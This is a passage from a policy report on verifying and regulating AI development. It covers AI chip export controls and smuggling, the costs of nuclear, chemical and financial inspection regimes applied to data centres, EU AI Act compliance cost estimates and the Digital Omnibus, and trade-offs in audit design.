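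Some industry groups also expect to lose sales abroad. Companies that support the bill disagree, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, and supporters argue that the United States could safely approve more exports to countries such as Malaysia if it knew where the chips went. Neither side can yet cite sales data from a market where tracking is mandatory. China restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, which shows that a government may turn away American chips for its own reasons even when they are legal to export.

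### How the rules have changed

The bureau tightened the original controls in October 2023 and extended them to the H20 chip in April 2025. Tighter rules can make smuggling more attractive by removing the legal alternative. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall once the United States lifted the H20 restriction.

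Licensing can bring some of this trade into the open. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) opened a legal route for selling certain chips to China under conditions. According to the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers, and buyers must screen remote users of the chips. But Roll Call reported that Nvidia had not sold any of its H200 chips to China by late April, and a legal route does little to reduce smuggling if nobody uses it.

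The latest change, in effect since 19 November 2026, requires sellers to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold for "significant" is roughly 760 H100s, which would take about ten years to complete the 10²⁶-operation training run. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This lets existing suppliers comply before the bureau punishes them, but it also gives their customers 90 more days of access.

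The same rule puts pressure on transit countries. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens import restrictions and tighter export rules against countries that tolerate evasion. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) forecasts higher costs for Thai data centres and an advantage for American cloud companies. Honest Thai operators would therefore pay for other companies' smuggling, and the exemption may not prevent chips from being diverted. A CBS News investigation, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some Chinese-owned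 companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

Congress may also decide to pay people who report smuggling. The Senate unanimously passed a whistleblower bill in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). CNAS had recommended such a programme, modelled on the one for securities fraud. It could encourage employees of front companies to report things that shipping documents don't show.

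### From where chips are to what they do

Regulators could check compliance with rules on how companies use chips by comparing purchases with an inventory, as in the Megaspeed case. This works best if sellers record every chip from the start, because after several resales the seller's list no longer shows who has each chip.

Regulators could also measure cheating directly by checking a random sample of exported chips, instead of inferring it from known cases. Suppose the bureau checked 1,000 chips and could not find 50 of them. If each chip went missing independently of the others, the bureau could estimate that between about 4% and 6% of all exported chips were missing, a far narrower range than Epoch AI's. Smuggled chips tend to disappear in large batches, so the sample would have to cover many buyers. Location verification could provide similar data for every chip that has it.

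Checking how a chip is used is harder than checking where it is. This is already a problem for the November rule, because a seller has to know its customer's customers. Late discovery also matters more for training than for smuggling. A smuggled chip remains useful for years, and cutting off its supplier still limits the buyer's next order. But a finished model can be copied and no longer depends on the chips that trained it.

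Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so American officers can expect little help from the authorities there. Inspectors under a treaty would have better access than the bureau has now, because China would have agreed to admit them. So would a US regulator checking a US developer, because it could enter the developer's data centres with legal authority. But the United States can tighten export controls on its own, whereas a treaty partner that changed the rules alone would risk ending the agreement. The United States issued the November rule just as President Trump began a trip to China to meet President Xi Jinping, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

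## Historical comparison: what older inspection regimes cost

Inspectors have checked nuclear plants, chemical factories, missile bases, banks and company accounts for decades. The inspection agencies' budgets include headquarters, laboratories, training and other costs that are easy to leave out when designing a new regime.

### Five regimes side by side

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the most useful figures on inspection costs. In 2023 its safeguards department, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million in extra contributions. Its 848 staff covered 1,367 sites and carried out 3,136 field verifications. Total funding came to about €139,000 per site, or €61,000 per verification. Only about 275 of the staff were inspectors who regularly travelled, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2022).

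The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) spends roughly €80 million a year on all its work. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises about 1,000 US banks and keeps resident examiners at the largest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron, requires many listed US companies to have an outside auditor test their financial controls. The table uses rounded recent figures for these four regimes.

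| Regime | Yearly cost | Inspectors | Sites | Cost per site | Who pays | A known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | €190 million | About 275 | 1,367 | €139,000 | Member states | Lost track of Iran's enriched uranium |
| Chemical weapons | About €80 million, for all OPCW work | Part of a staff of about 500 | About 5,000 industrial sites, of which 210–241 get a visit each year | At most €16,000, or €330,000–380,000 per visit | Member states | Syria kept and used undeclared weapons |
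| New START | Spread across defence budgets | Teams of up to ten | A few dozen bases and depots | No reliable figure | Each government, for its own team | Visits stopped in 2020 and never resumed |
| US national banks | About $1.2 billion | Over 2,000 | About 1,000 | $1.2 million | The banks, through fees | Missed warnings about fake accounts at Wells Fargo |
| US company accounts | About $400 million for the public body that inspects auditors | Private audit firms | Thousands of companies | About $219,000 in added audit fees | The audited company | KPMG obtained secret inspection plans |

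The costs per site cover different services. The nuclear average includes many small locations that hold little material, while a large bank may have dozens of examiners all year. The figure for company accounts is GAO's 2025 estimate of the median rise in audit fees when a company first has to get the additional audit, so it excludes the cost of the company's own staff.

### Declarations checked by sampling

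New START used a small number of visits to check a detailed declaration. Each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with a unique identifier for each. Inspectors arrived at short notice, chose a missile and counted its warheads. Ten of the 18 yearly visits could go to bases with deployed weapons. If a state had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten random picks would have had a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If it had cheated on only 1%, the chance would have been about 10%. That was acceptable because a handful of extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between the two countries, but one hidden AI training run might matter much more.

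The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adjusts its inspection effort to the level of danger. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that analysts work out each route by which a state could get material for a weapon and estimate how long it would take. The agency checks short routes that involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, more often and more intensively. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all the states to which the agency has applied its revised method.

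An AI regime could use the same approach, but it would need shorter timescales. The agency's shortest category covers routes of two years or less, whereas the 30,000-chip training run described earlier takes a little over three months.

Sampling works only on what a state has declared. In 2023 the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 74 states, but for 107 others it could conclude this only about declared material. The difference depends largely on the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access and information. The agency developed it after discovering that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking its declared material. Similarly, checking declared AI compute would not be enough to rule out hidden data centres.

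### Seals and cameras in place of visits

A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records what happened in between. The IAEA notes that cameras and radiation detectors can monitor a reactor's refuelling, which may take weeks, without an inspector present. In 2023 the agency verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and received data remotely from 165 facilities. Inspectors can check a newer type of seal on the spot instead of sending it back to headquarters.

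By June 2025 the department had about 55,600 items of this equipment in use, which had cost over €259 million, or about €190,000 for each site under safeguards. It expects that from the late 2020s, replacing them will take more money than it has received in the past. A budget for AI monitoring that covered only the first set of devices would also fall short when they needed replacing.

Remote monitoring has not made visits unnecessary. The IAEA reported monitoring 142 facilities remotely and spending 12,767 days in the field in 2020. By 2023, it was monitoring 165 facilities remotely, but field days had risen to 14,302. The pandemic disrupted travel in 2020, so comparing the two years cannot show how many visits remote monitoring replaced.

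Monitoring equipment is cheaper to install when designers plan for it, so the agency works with the builders of new types of reactor before construction starts. Governments could likewise ask data centre builders to leave room for network taps and power sensors, even before agreeing on what to monitor.

Inspectors can lose track of nuclear material when their access ends, as happened in Iran. In February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped all field verification there because of the war. According to the IAEA's statement to its board (2026), by June it had gone almost 12 months without being able to visit the sites bombed a year earlier, and it had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where material is. The unverified material included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four governments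 said the IAEA could draw no conclusion about it for 2025.

The agency reported that it no longer knew, which is better than a false assurance, but restarting the cameras would not restore the missing record. After a similar gap at a data centre, inspectors could recount the chips but might never learn what had run on them.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, but it may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours.

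No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A request is a public accusation, and a government that makes one loses credibility if inspectors find nothing. It may also have to reveal how it became suspicious. The power to request an inspection might still deter cheating, but after almost three decades without a request, a state may doubt that anyone would make one.

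Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018, so the declaration had been incomplete. Member states relied on special investigation teams instead of a challenge inspection. This work still costs money, and the Republic of Korea's *Biennial Program and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) welcomed the first inclusion of a Syria fund in the proposed budget.

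An AI treaty could make challenge inspections less dramatic by giving each side a yearly quota that it is expected to use, as New START did with its inspections. A state could then inspect a suspicious building without accusing anyone. But the quota would have to cover undeclared sites, which New START's ordinary inspections did not.

### Yearly budgets, fees and small firms

Member states fund the nuclear and chemical inspectorates through compulsory contributions, so inspected companies cannot threaten to withhold fees, but governments can freeze the budget. For 2026 and 2027, IAEA members rejected a proposed price adjustment of 3.8% a year, according to the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). If costs rise by that much, the same budget will buy about 7% less in 2027 than in 2025. Nuclear verification receives €171.4 million a year from the operational budget. The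 department's full plans for 2026 cost €223.7 million, of which it still had to find about €51 million.

The department mostly lacks money for future improvements. The regular budget pays for inspections, but better equipment and methods increasingly depend on donors, as the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains. That would be a poor arrangement for AI, where methods become outdated much faster than in nuclear energy.

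Under budget pressure, the OPCW planned 210 visits to chemical industry sites for 2026, down from the usual 241. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India urged it to return to 241 in 2027, having argued in an earlier statement that the frozen budget could have paid for 241 visits in 2026 too. With about 5,000 sites, the average interval between visits to a site is 21 years at 241 visits a year and 24 years at 210, though inspectors visit the most dangerous sites far more often.

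Verification also competes with an agency's other work for funding. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that safeguards take "most" of the IAEA's regular budget and leave technical help for developing countries dependent on voluntary contributions. The true share is 39%, and Iran has an obvious interest in weaker safeguards. But many states joined the nuclear regime partly for the technical help, so an AI agency that offered only inspections might attract fewer members.

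Bank supervisors avoid yearly budget fights by charging the banks. The OCC receives no money from Congress, and it can spend about eight times as much per bank as the IAEA spends per site. The danger is that a supervisor comes to depend on the banks it oversees. Washington Mutual supplied 12–15% of the revenue of another fee-funded supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was slow to act against the bank's risky lending. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. Banks could also choose their supervisor by changing their type of licence, so strict supervisors feared losing customers. If six frontier developers shared an AI regulator's costs equally, each would supply 17% of its income. The fee should therefore be compulsory, and companies should not be able to choose who inspects them.

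Wells Fargo shows that access alone does not make resident examiners effective. The bank's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, even though the OCC had examiners with legal powers and desks at the bank. The OCC's own review later found that its examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints in early 2010, more than six years before the scandal became public, but had not followed them up properly.

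Sarbanes-Oxley shows how fixed costs burden small firms. An extra $219,000 in audit fees is 0.4% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million. A company with sales of $50 billion pays more, but even 20 times that amount would be less than 0.01% of its revenue. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission responded by exempting many smaller companies from the outside audit of controls. An AI law could exempt small developers if they pose little danger, but a small developer with a very capable model would need the full check.

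The law also created a public board, funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers, to inspect the auditors. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Even if an inspector keeps its planned inspections secret, staff who leave to join a firm it inspects can reveal them.

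### A rough estimate for data centres

At the IAEA's 2023 average of €139,000 per site, checking 50 data centres would cost about €7 million a year, and checking 1,000 would cost €139 million. Dividing all the costs in the department's 2026 plan by the same number of sites would raise the average to €164,000 and the totals to about €8 million and €164 million. The next table uses the 2023 costs per verification and per day in the field to show how much the total depends on how often inspectors visit.

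| Level of checking | Per site | 50 data centres | 1,000 data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visit a year | €61,000 | €3 million | €61 million |
| Nuclear average, about 2.3 visits | €139,000 | €7 million | €139 million |
| One inspector present every day | €4.8 million | €240 million | €4.8 billion |

The last row probably overstates the cost of daily presence, because it includes a full share of laboratory and headquarters costs for each extra day. The first two rows probably understate the cost of a small regime for the same reason. About 40% of the IAEA's regular verification budget goes to the divisions that inspect states. The other 60%, about €103 million, mainly pays for instruments, analysis, computing and management. If an AI agency needed a quarter of those overheads even with few sites, checking 50 data centres at the nuclear rate would cost about €28 million, four times the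 simple estimate.

The true cost could be lower because chips are easy to count. Each is a separate object and can carry a serial number, whereas nuclear material often comes as powder, liquid or gas that inspectors have to weigh and sample. The IAEA spends €12.6 million a year on analytical services that a chip inventory would not need. One visit a year plus cameras might be enough to check compliance with a rule about where chips are.

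A rule about what chips do would be much more expensive to check. Fuel stays in a reactor for months or years, so a sealed reactor is good evidence that nobody has moved the fuel. But a sealed rack of chips can switch from serving customers to forbidden training within an hour. Inspectors would also have to monitor the data leaving the building, because copying model weights, unlike stealing uranium, leaves no gap in the inventory.

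Protecting commercial secrets would also raise costs. Nuclear inspectors can often measure material without learning how to build a better plant, but people who read training code can seldom avoid learning trade secrets. The IAEA's average includes nothing comparable to the neutral data centres and confidential computing described earlier. Staff may also cost more. Pay and benefits make up 74% of the agency's operational budget, so if the same share applied to verification and AI experts cost twice as much, the average would rise from €139,000 to about €242,000 per site.

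The earlier treaty example assumed ten inspectors per data centre, at about $2 million a year, more than ten times the nuclear average. The IAEA has roughly one inspector for every five sites. Each figure is defensible for a different kind of rule, so a government has to decide whether to count chips or follow workloads before it can estimate what AI verification will cost.

New inspectors also take time to train. The IAEA's introductory course lasts six months, and 11 inspectors completed it in the year to June 2025. At that rate, an agency that needed 100 inspectors would take about nine years to train them.

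### Which nuclear tools could transfer

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states. The study considers how hard each would be to build, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would support it and how soon it could start. It discusses three in detail:

- **A database of public information (high feasibility).** The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers and trade announcements twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries. Researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
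- **Voluntary reports (medium).** States can tell the agency more than they have to, or report more often. AI developers could do the same with incidents and test results, but only if they wanted to.
- **A full inventory (low).** Nuclear plants list all their material by type, quantity and place. Data centres could list their chips and other hardware in confidence, but this needs an authority that can compel them.

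The ratings measure how easy a tool is to introduce, not how well it would detect cheating. Rating the tools on detection would nearly reverse their order. A public database would miss anything a company kept secret, while an inventory is the basis of compute accounting. Krawec's more useful finding may be that the nuclear system works by comparing what states report, what inspectors find and what outsiders publish. Inspectors could use a cheap database to find where an inventory looks wrong.

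Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", but notes that many writers have rejected the idea because of differences in the technology, enforcement and the role of states. These objections are serious because private companies lead AI development, the main ingredients are useful almost everywhere, and no treaty yet obliges anyone to admit inspectors. They count against copying the whole agency, but they don't rule out adopting its seals, inventories or random visits, which a national regulator could also use.

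## Estimates and surveys: compliance burden and competing goals

An inspection agency's budget leaves out what the inspected companies spend on records, staff and assessors, and what they lose while waiting. Most estimates of these costs concern the EU's AI Act, and the most quoted one predates the Act.

### The 17% figure

The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) estimated the cost of compliance for an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000. The Commission paid the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consulting firms to do the research. They listed the tasks that five requirements would create, such as checking training data and keeping records, and estimated how long each would take. At €32 an hour, the 343 hours of work would cost €10,977 a year. Part-time staff, security tests and extra data brought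 the total to €29,277, or 17% of the system's value. Most experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 was too low for AI specialists. At twice that wage, the share would be about 31%.

The 17% applies only to high-risk systems, and only to a company that did none of the required work before. The Center for Data Innovation (2021), part of the American think tank ITIF, left out both conditions and concluded that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. It seems to have multiplied 17% by all EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025, which the study's higher forecast put at about €182 billion. If 10% of systems are high-risk, as the study assumed, the total is about €3 billion, before subtracting work that companies do anyway. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study's researchers corrected the error. The Parliament Magazine later still published *€31bn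 cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE that lists the 2021 study among its sources.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gave a much lower estimate, putting total compliance costs at €100–500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2–5% for verification.

Much of the disagreement concerned quality management systems, which the Act requires for high-risk AI. These are a company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought it misleading to count this cost, because most AI companies already had such systems. Ben Mueller counted it in his report for the Center for Data Innovation. Counting it makes more sense for a new software company, which may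 not have a quality system, than for an established maker of medical devices, which probably does.

The 2021 study estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000–330,050 to set one up and get a first product assessed, plus €71,400 a year afterwards. A company that only had to upgrade its system would pay €117,750–174,800 at the start. These figures come largely from one expert at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees and one medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop considered them the most realistic.

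### Costs for the largest models

The cost of compliance for a frontier model rises much more slowly than the cost of building it. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published by The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding draft then under negotiation. It assumed five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and documentation. The total came to about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, or 1.34% of the €61 million needed to build it, and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶ operations, or 0.07% of €2 billion.

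Those percentages are low partly because the calculation charges the full price of the chips to a single model. If a company used the same chips for four models, the share for the largest would be about 0.26%, which is still small. The calculation also leaves out delay and allows only about €410,000 for the largest model's outside evaluation, well below the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues expect an audit of several months to cost.

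California's SB 53 requires no outside audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits and created a new state agency (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025), but Governor Newsom vetoed it. At Brundage and colleagues' price of $300,000–600,000, an audit lasting a few weeks would cost a company just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold 0.06–0.12% of its revenue. The fee alone is a weak argument against auditing companies of that size.

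### What companies report

Surveys are less consistent, and industry groups sponsored most of them. TechnoMetrica's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), published by the trade group ACT, covers 557 technology companies with up to 250 employees. Of these, 43% expected compliance to cost $5,000–25,000 a year, 26% expected $25,000–100,000, and 5% expected more. Among developers, 59% said regulation had delayed a product, and 35% had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules. The most affected features were data handling and safety checks, which the rules may have been meant to change. The survey also found that 61% of companies expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust.

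ACT also claims that small European technology companies lose an average of €94,000–322,000 a year because AI models and launches reach them late. That is hard to reconcile with its own survey, in which the median company using AI planned to spend about $20,000 on it in 2025 and the median developer about $46,000. A few companies with very large losses could raise the average, but the average is a poor guide to what a typical company loses.

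ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports on a 2026 survey by DutchBasecamp, which supports start-ups, and the technology industry group CCIA. Nearly a quarter of founders said they had spent more than 30% of their budgets on compliance, and 45% had paused or cancelled features. These answers cover all regulation, not just AI rules. Because of regulation, 24% had moved their headquarters or were considering it, though the European Commission's research centre put the share of venture-backed start-ups that actually move at 3.3–4.3%. The survey's more useful finding may be that much of the cost came from not knowing what the rules would require.

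*Making digital regulation work* (2025), published on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that meeting the AI Act's technical standards will cost small companies about €200,000 a year or more, which is higher than most companies in the ACT survey expected. One of the underlying study's authors runs an AI testing company, which could benefit from stricter rules, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, which represents companies that would benefit from lighter ones.

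### The savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) claimed that the AI part would save €297–433 million a year.

| Proposed change | Claimed saving per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
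| High-risk rules start later | €68–204 million | Costs would be 34% higher without technical standards |
| The AI Office takes over some national supervision | €3.7 million | 55 EU staff do the work of 117 national staff |
| Mid-sized companies write simpler documents | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies save €2,000 each |
| Companies need not register systems they consider exempt | €0.15 million | 1,485 companies save €100 each |

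The largest saving, between half and three quarters of the total, depends on the assumed €1,000 per company. The Commission chose that figure after a survey of 44 companies, in which the most common answer was the range from €0 to €10,000. The 34% average comes from the same survey, and the Commission seems to have counted the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57%. One of the two main estimates could therefore easily be too high and the other too low.

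*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) points out that the calculation also leaves out any costs the changes would create. Without registration, for example, authorities would have more trouble finding companies that wrongly consider themselves exempt. At the Commission's rate of €60,000 per official, three extra officials across the EU would cost more than companies would save.

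The EU adopted an amended version of its AI Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amended act postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

### Small companies and new entrants

Fixed costs are the strongest reason to expect AI rules to favour large companies. The 2021 study assumed that half of most set-up and audit costs are the same for companies of any size. The table applies the study's formula to companies without a quality management system.

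| Employees | First-year cost for one product | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

A company with ten employees pays about two thirds as much as one with 100, and more than six times as much per employee. Some interviewees said they might avoid regulated products. The researchers accepted that the initial cost could deter new companies but expected it to matter less to companies that already had a quality system.

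The Commission nevertheless decided against exempting small companies, because their software can reach millions of people. The Omnibus instead extends some relief to companies with fewer than 750 employees and at most €150 million in turnover or €129 million in total assets. Simpler documents would save them about €2,000 per system, or 1% of the lowest set-up cost in the 2021 study. Lighter requirements for quality management could save much more, but the Commission has not estimated how much. A study on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform estimated that a small company would still pay €229,444 even if it used shared test centres and innovation hubs.

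### Speed

The 2021 study did not estimate the cost of waiting for approval, which could be the largest cost. Comparable security certificates take up to two months in the Netherlands and about three in France. For a product that would earn €500,000 a month, a delay of two to three months would cost €1–1.5 million, at least 40 times the study's €23,000 estimate for an outside assessment.

Delay is worth accepting if the check might stop a harmful product, and companies can shorten it by involving assessors before development ends. Exempting old products also avoids delays, but it lets companies keep old systems outside the rules by not substantially improving them. Under the Omnibus, most high-risk systems on the market before December 2027 have to meet the new requirements only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards.

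### Secrets and privacy

An auditor adds less to the risk of a leak when more people already have access to a company's secrets. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year. If 1,000 employees know the secret, ten auditors raise the total risk from 63.2% to 63.6%. If only 20 employees know it, ten auditors raise the risk from 2.0% to 3.0%. Auditors can read widely shared documents at little extra risk, but they should examine closely held secrets, such as model weights, on the company's own machines or through confidential computing.

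Security and verification can also support each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. If the weights cannot leave, thieves cannot take them and inspectors know where every copy of the model runs.

Customers' privacy is harder to protect, because the evidence a regulator needs may include their conversations. Deleting transcripts after 30 days protects customers, but an auditor who visits every 90 days can then read only a third of the transcripts. Keeping a random 1% for longer would be a reasonable compromise. By the sampling formula used earlier for provable inference, that sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of 300 conversations affected by a breach. Someone other than the company would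 have to choose the sample, and even 1% of a popular service's transcripts would contain many private conversations.

Checks for discrimination create a similar conflict, since comparing a system's results by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity. The Omnibus lets more developers use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if strictly necessary. Among other safeguards, they have to consider using less sensitive or artificial data first, and they have to delete the sensitive data on time.

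### Open publication

Rules for published models have to work before release, because a developer can't recall the copies or monitor how others use them. The draft whose compliance costs The Future Society estimated would have covered free and open-source models as well as commercial ones. A university or volunteer group that publishes a model may have no sales revenue to pay for compliance.

If the rules discouraged developers from publishing models openly, other companies would lose access to them too. In the ACT survey, 28% of developers built on open-source or locally run models. Publication also makes some verification easier, since anyone can test the model and recomputation no longer exposes a secret. A regulator could therefore subsidise the tests for small open developers, but it should not waive them for models that could do serious harm.

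### The regulator's other work

EU governments told the Commission that they lack people qualified to oversee AI and have to compete with private companies to hire them. The Commission estimated €60,000 a year per official, while The Future Society found a job at Anthropic testing models for dangerous abilities that paid about €425,000, roughly seven times as much. An official auditing a frontier developer can't spend that time checking AI used in hiring, credit or medicine.

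The Commission estimated that the AI Office needed 50 more enforcement staff, partly to supervise at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models. The next example uses those numbers. If each official works 220 days a year, the regulator has 11,000 days, enough for one of two plans:

- a shallow audit of all 230 systems, with about 48 days for each;
- a deep audit of 20 systems, with 550 days for each.

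Suppose that breaches would cause €1 billion of harm a year without audits, and that finding a breach prevents its harm. Deep audits find 70% of breaches, as in the earlier examples, and shallow ones find 30%. The table shows the harm prevented if the regulator gives the deep audits to the 20 most dangerous systems.

| Share of harm from the 20 most dangerous systems | 20 deep audits | 230 shallow audits |
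|---|---|---|
| 9% (harm evenly spread) | €61 million | €300 million |
| 43% | €300 million | €300 million |
| 50% | €350 million | €300 million |
| 90% | €630 million | €300 million |

Deep audits are better if the top 20 systems cause more than 43% of the harm. This probably holds for catastrophic risks from frontier models, which only a few companies can build. Discrimination by hiring software is probably spread across many more suppliers and employers, which favours shallow audits. An office responsible for both should audit them at different depths.

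The regulator also has to know which systems are dangerous. If only half of its 20 choices are right, deep audits prevent €318 million of harm in the last row, barely more than shallow audits. It could first spend ten days reviewing each of the 230 systems, which would leave time for 15 deep audits. If these reviews made 80% of its choices correct, the deep audits would prevent about €379 million of harm, plus any harm prevented by the reviews themselves. Deterrence, which the example leaves out, is a reason to choose a few of the deep audits at random.

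### Size thresholds

Exempting small companies or models is the simplest way to reduce the burden. The Future Society counted ten models above 10²⁴ operations in 2023, about two of which were above 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ would have covered about eight more models and, at €820,000 each, added about €6.6 million in costs. The lower threshold was cheap then, but it would now cover many more models.

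Thresholds based on company size match the danger less well. A start-up with fewer than 750 employees and few customers could have a very capable model and still qualify for the Omnibus's relief, which includes special limits on fines. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, the choice of which companies to cover will also help shape how California's law works. For frontier models, the safer choice is to base the main duties on capability or compute and use company size only to decide who gets financial help.

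### Risk-based targeting

The AI Act targets uses of AI rather than companies. The Commission expected 5–15% of AI applications to be high-risk, and total costs rise in proportion to that share. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified more than 2,400 uses of AI at 628 German start-ups. It found the regulatory impact broader than often assumed and recommends that the EU revisit its estimate of the high-risk share.

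Targeting saves money only if companies classify themselves honestly. The Omnibus narrows the Act's definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. That spares harmless products but gives companies another exemption to claim, and as in New York City, exemptions that companies don't have to declare are hard to check.

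### Mutual recognition

If several authorities accept the same audit, a company pays for it once. The 2021 study estimated that an AI assessment would cost €16,800 instead of €23,000 if it were combined with an existing product assessment. In the consultation on the Omnibus, companies often asked for compliance with one law to count under others. The adopted version moves in that direction, with technical standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws.

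Duplicate audits can be useful because a second auditor may find breaches the first missed. Suppose three jurisdictions each require a $450,000 audit that finds half of all breaches. If what each audit misses is independent of what the others miss, the three together find 87.5% for $1.35 million. A single audit accepted by all three jurisdictions finds 50% for $450,000, and a deeper one finds 70% for about $1 million. If all three auditors would use the same method, the extra audits add little and accepting a single audit is clearly better. Regulators should agree on minimum standards before they accept each other's audits, or companies will choose the most lenient auditor.

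### Legal protection for certified companies

A legal advantage can persuade companies to accept audits that no law requires. Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit and certification halves that chance. Certification is then worth $2.5 million to the developer, far more than the cost of a $450,000 audit. But the public gains only if the audit makes the product safer. If it does not, injured people lose some of their legal protection and the developer has less reason to be careful.

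California's SB 813 avoids the worst version of this problem because an audit is only one piece of evidence in court. Stronger protection should at least lapse if the company misled its auditor or later ignored a known danger. The EU protects companies differently, by letting them use technical standards to show that they comply with the AI Act. This makes their duties clearer without limiting what victims can claim, but it helps little until the standards are ready.

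### Compliance work done by AI

AI can write records, compare them with the rules and look for gaps. In the 2021 study, compliance and an outside assessment cost about €52,000 per system, including about €15,800 for the company's own administrative work and technical documents. If AI did 80% of that work at negligible cost, the total would fall by about 24%. Larger savings would require assessors to use AI too, because their fees are €18,200.

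Making documents cheaper to produce also makes them easier to fake. A company could generate hundreds of pages describing tests it never ran, and checking them by hand would be expensive, since human reviewers in the study cost €400 an hour. Regulators should therefore ask for original logs and test results, and use AI to find contradictions for people to investigate.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that rival states could let an AI system they both trust evaluate each other's models and report only the result. They also suggest training AI systems to refuse work that would break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.
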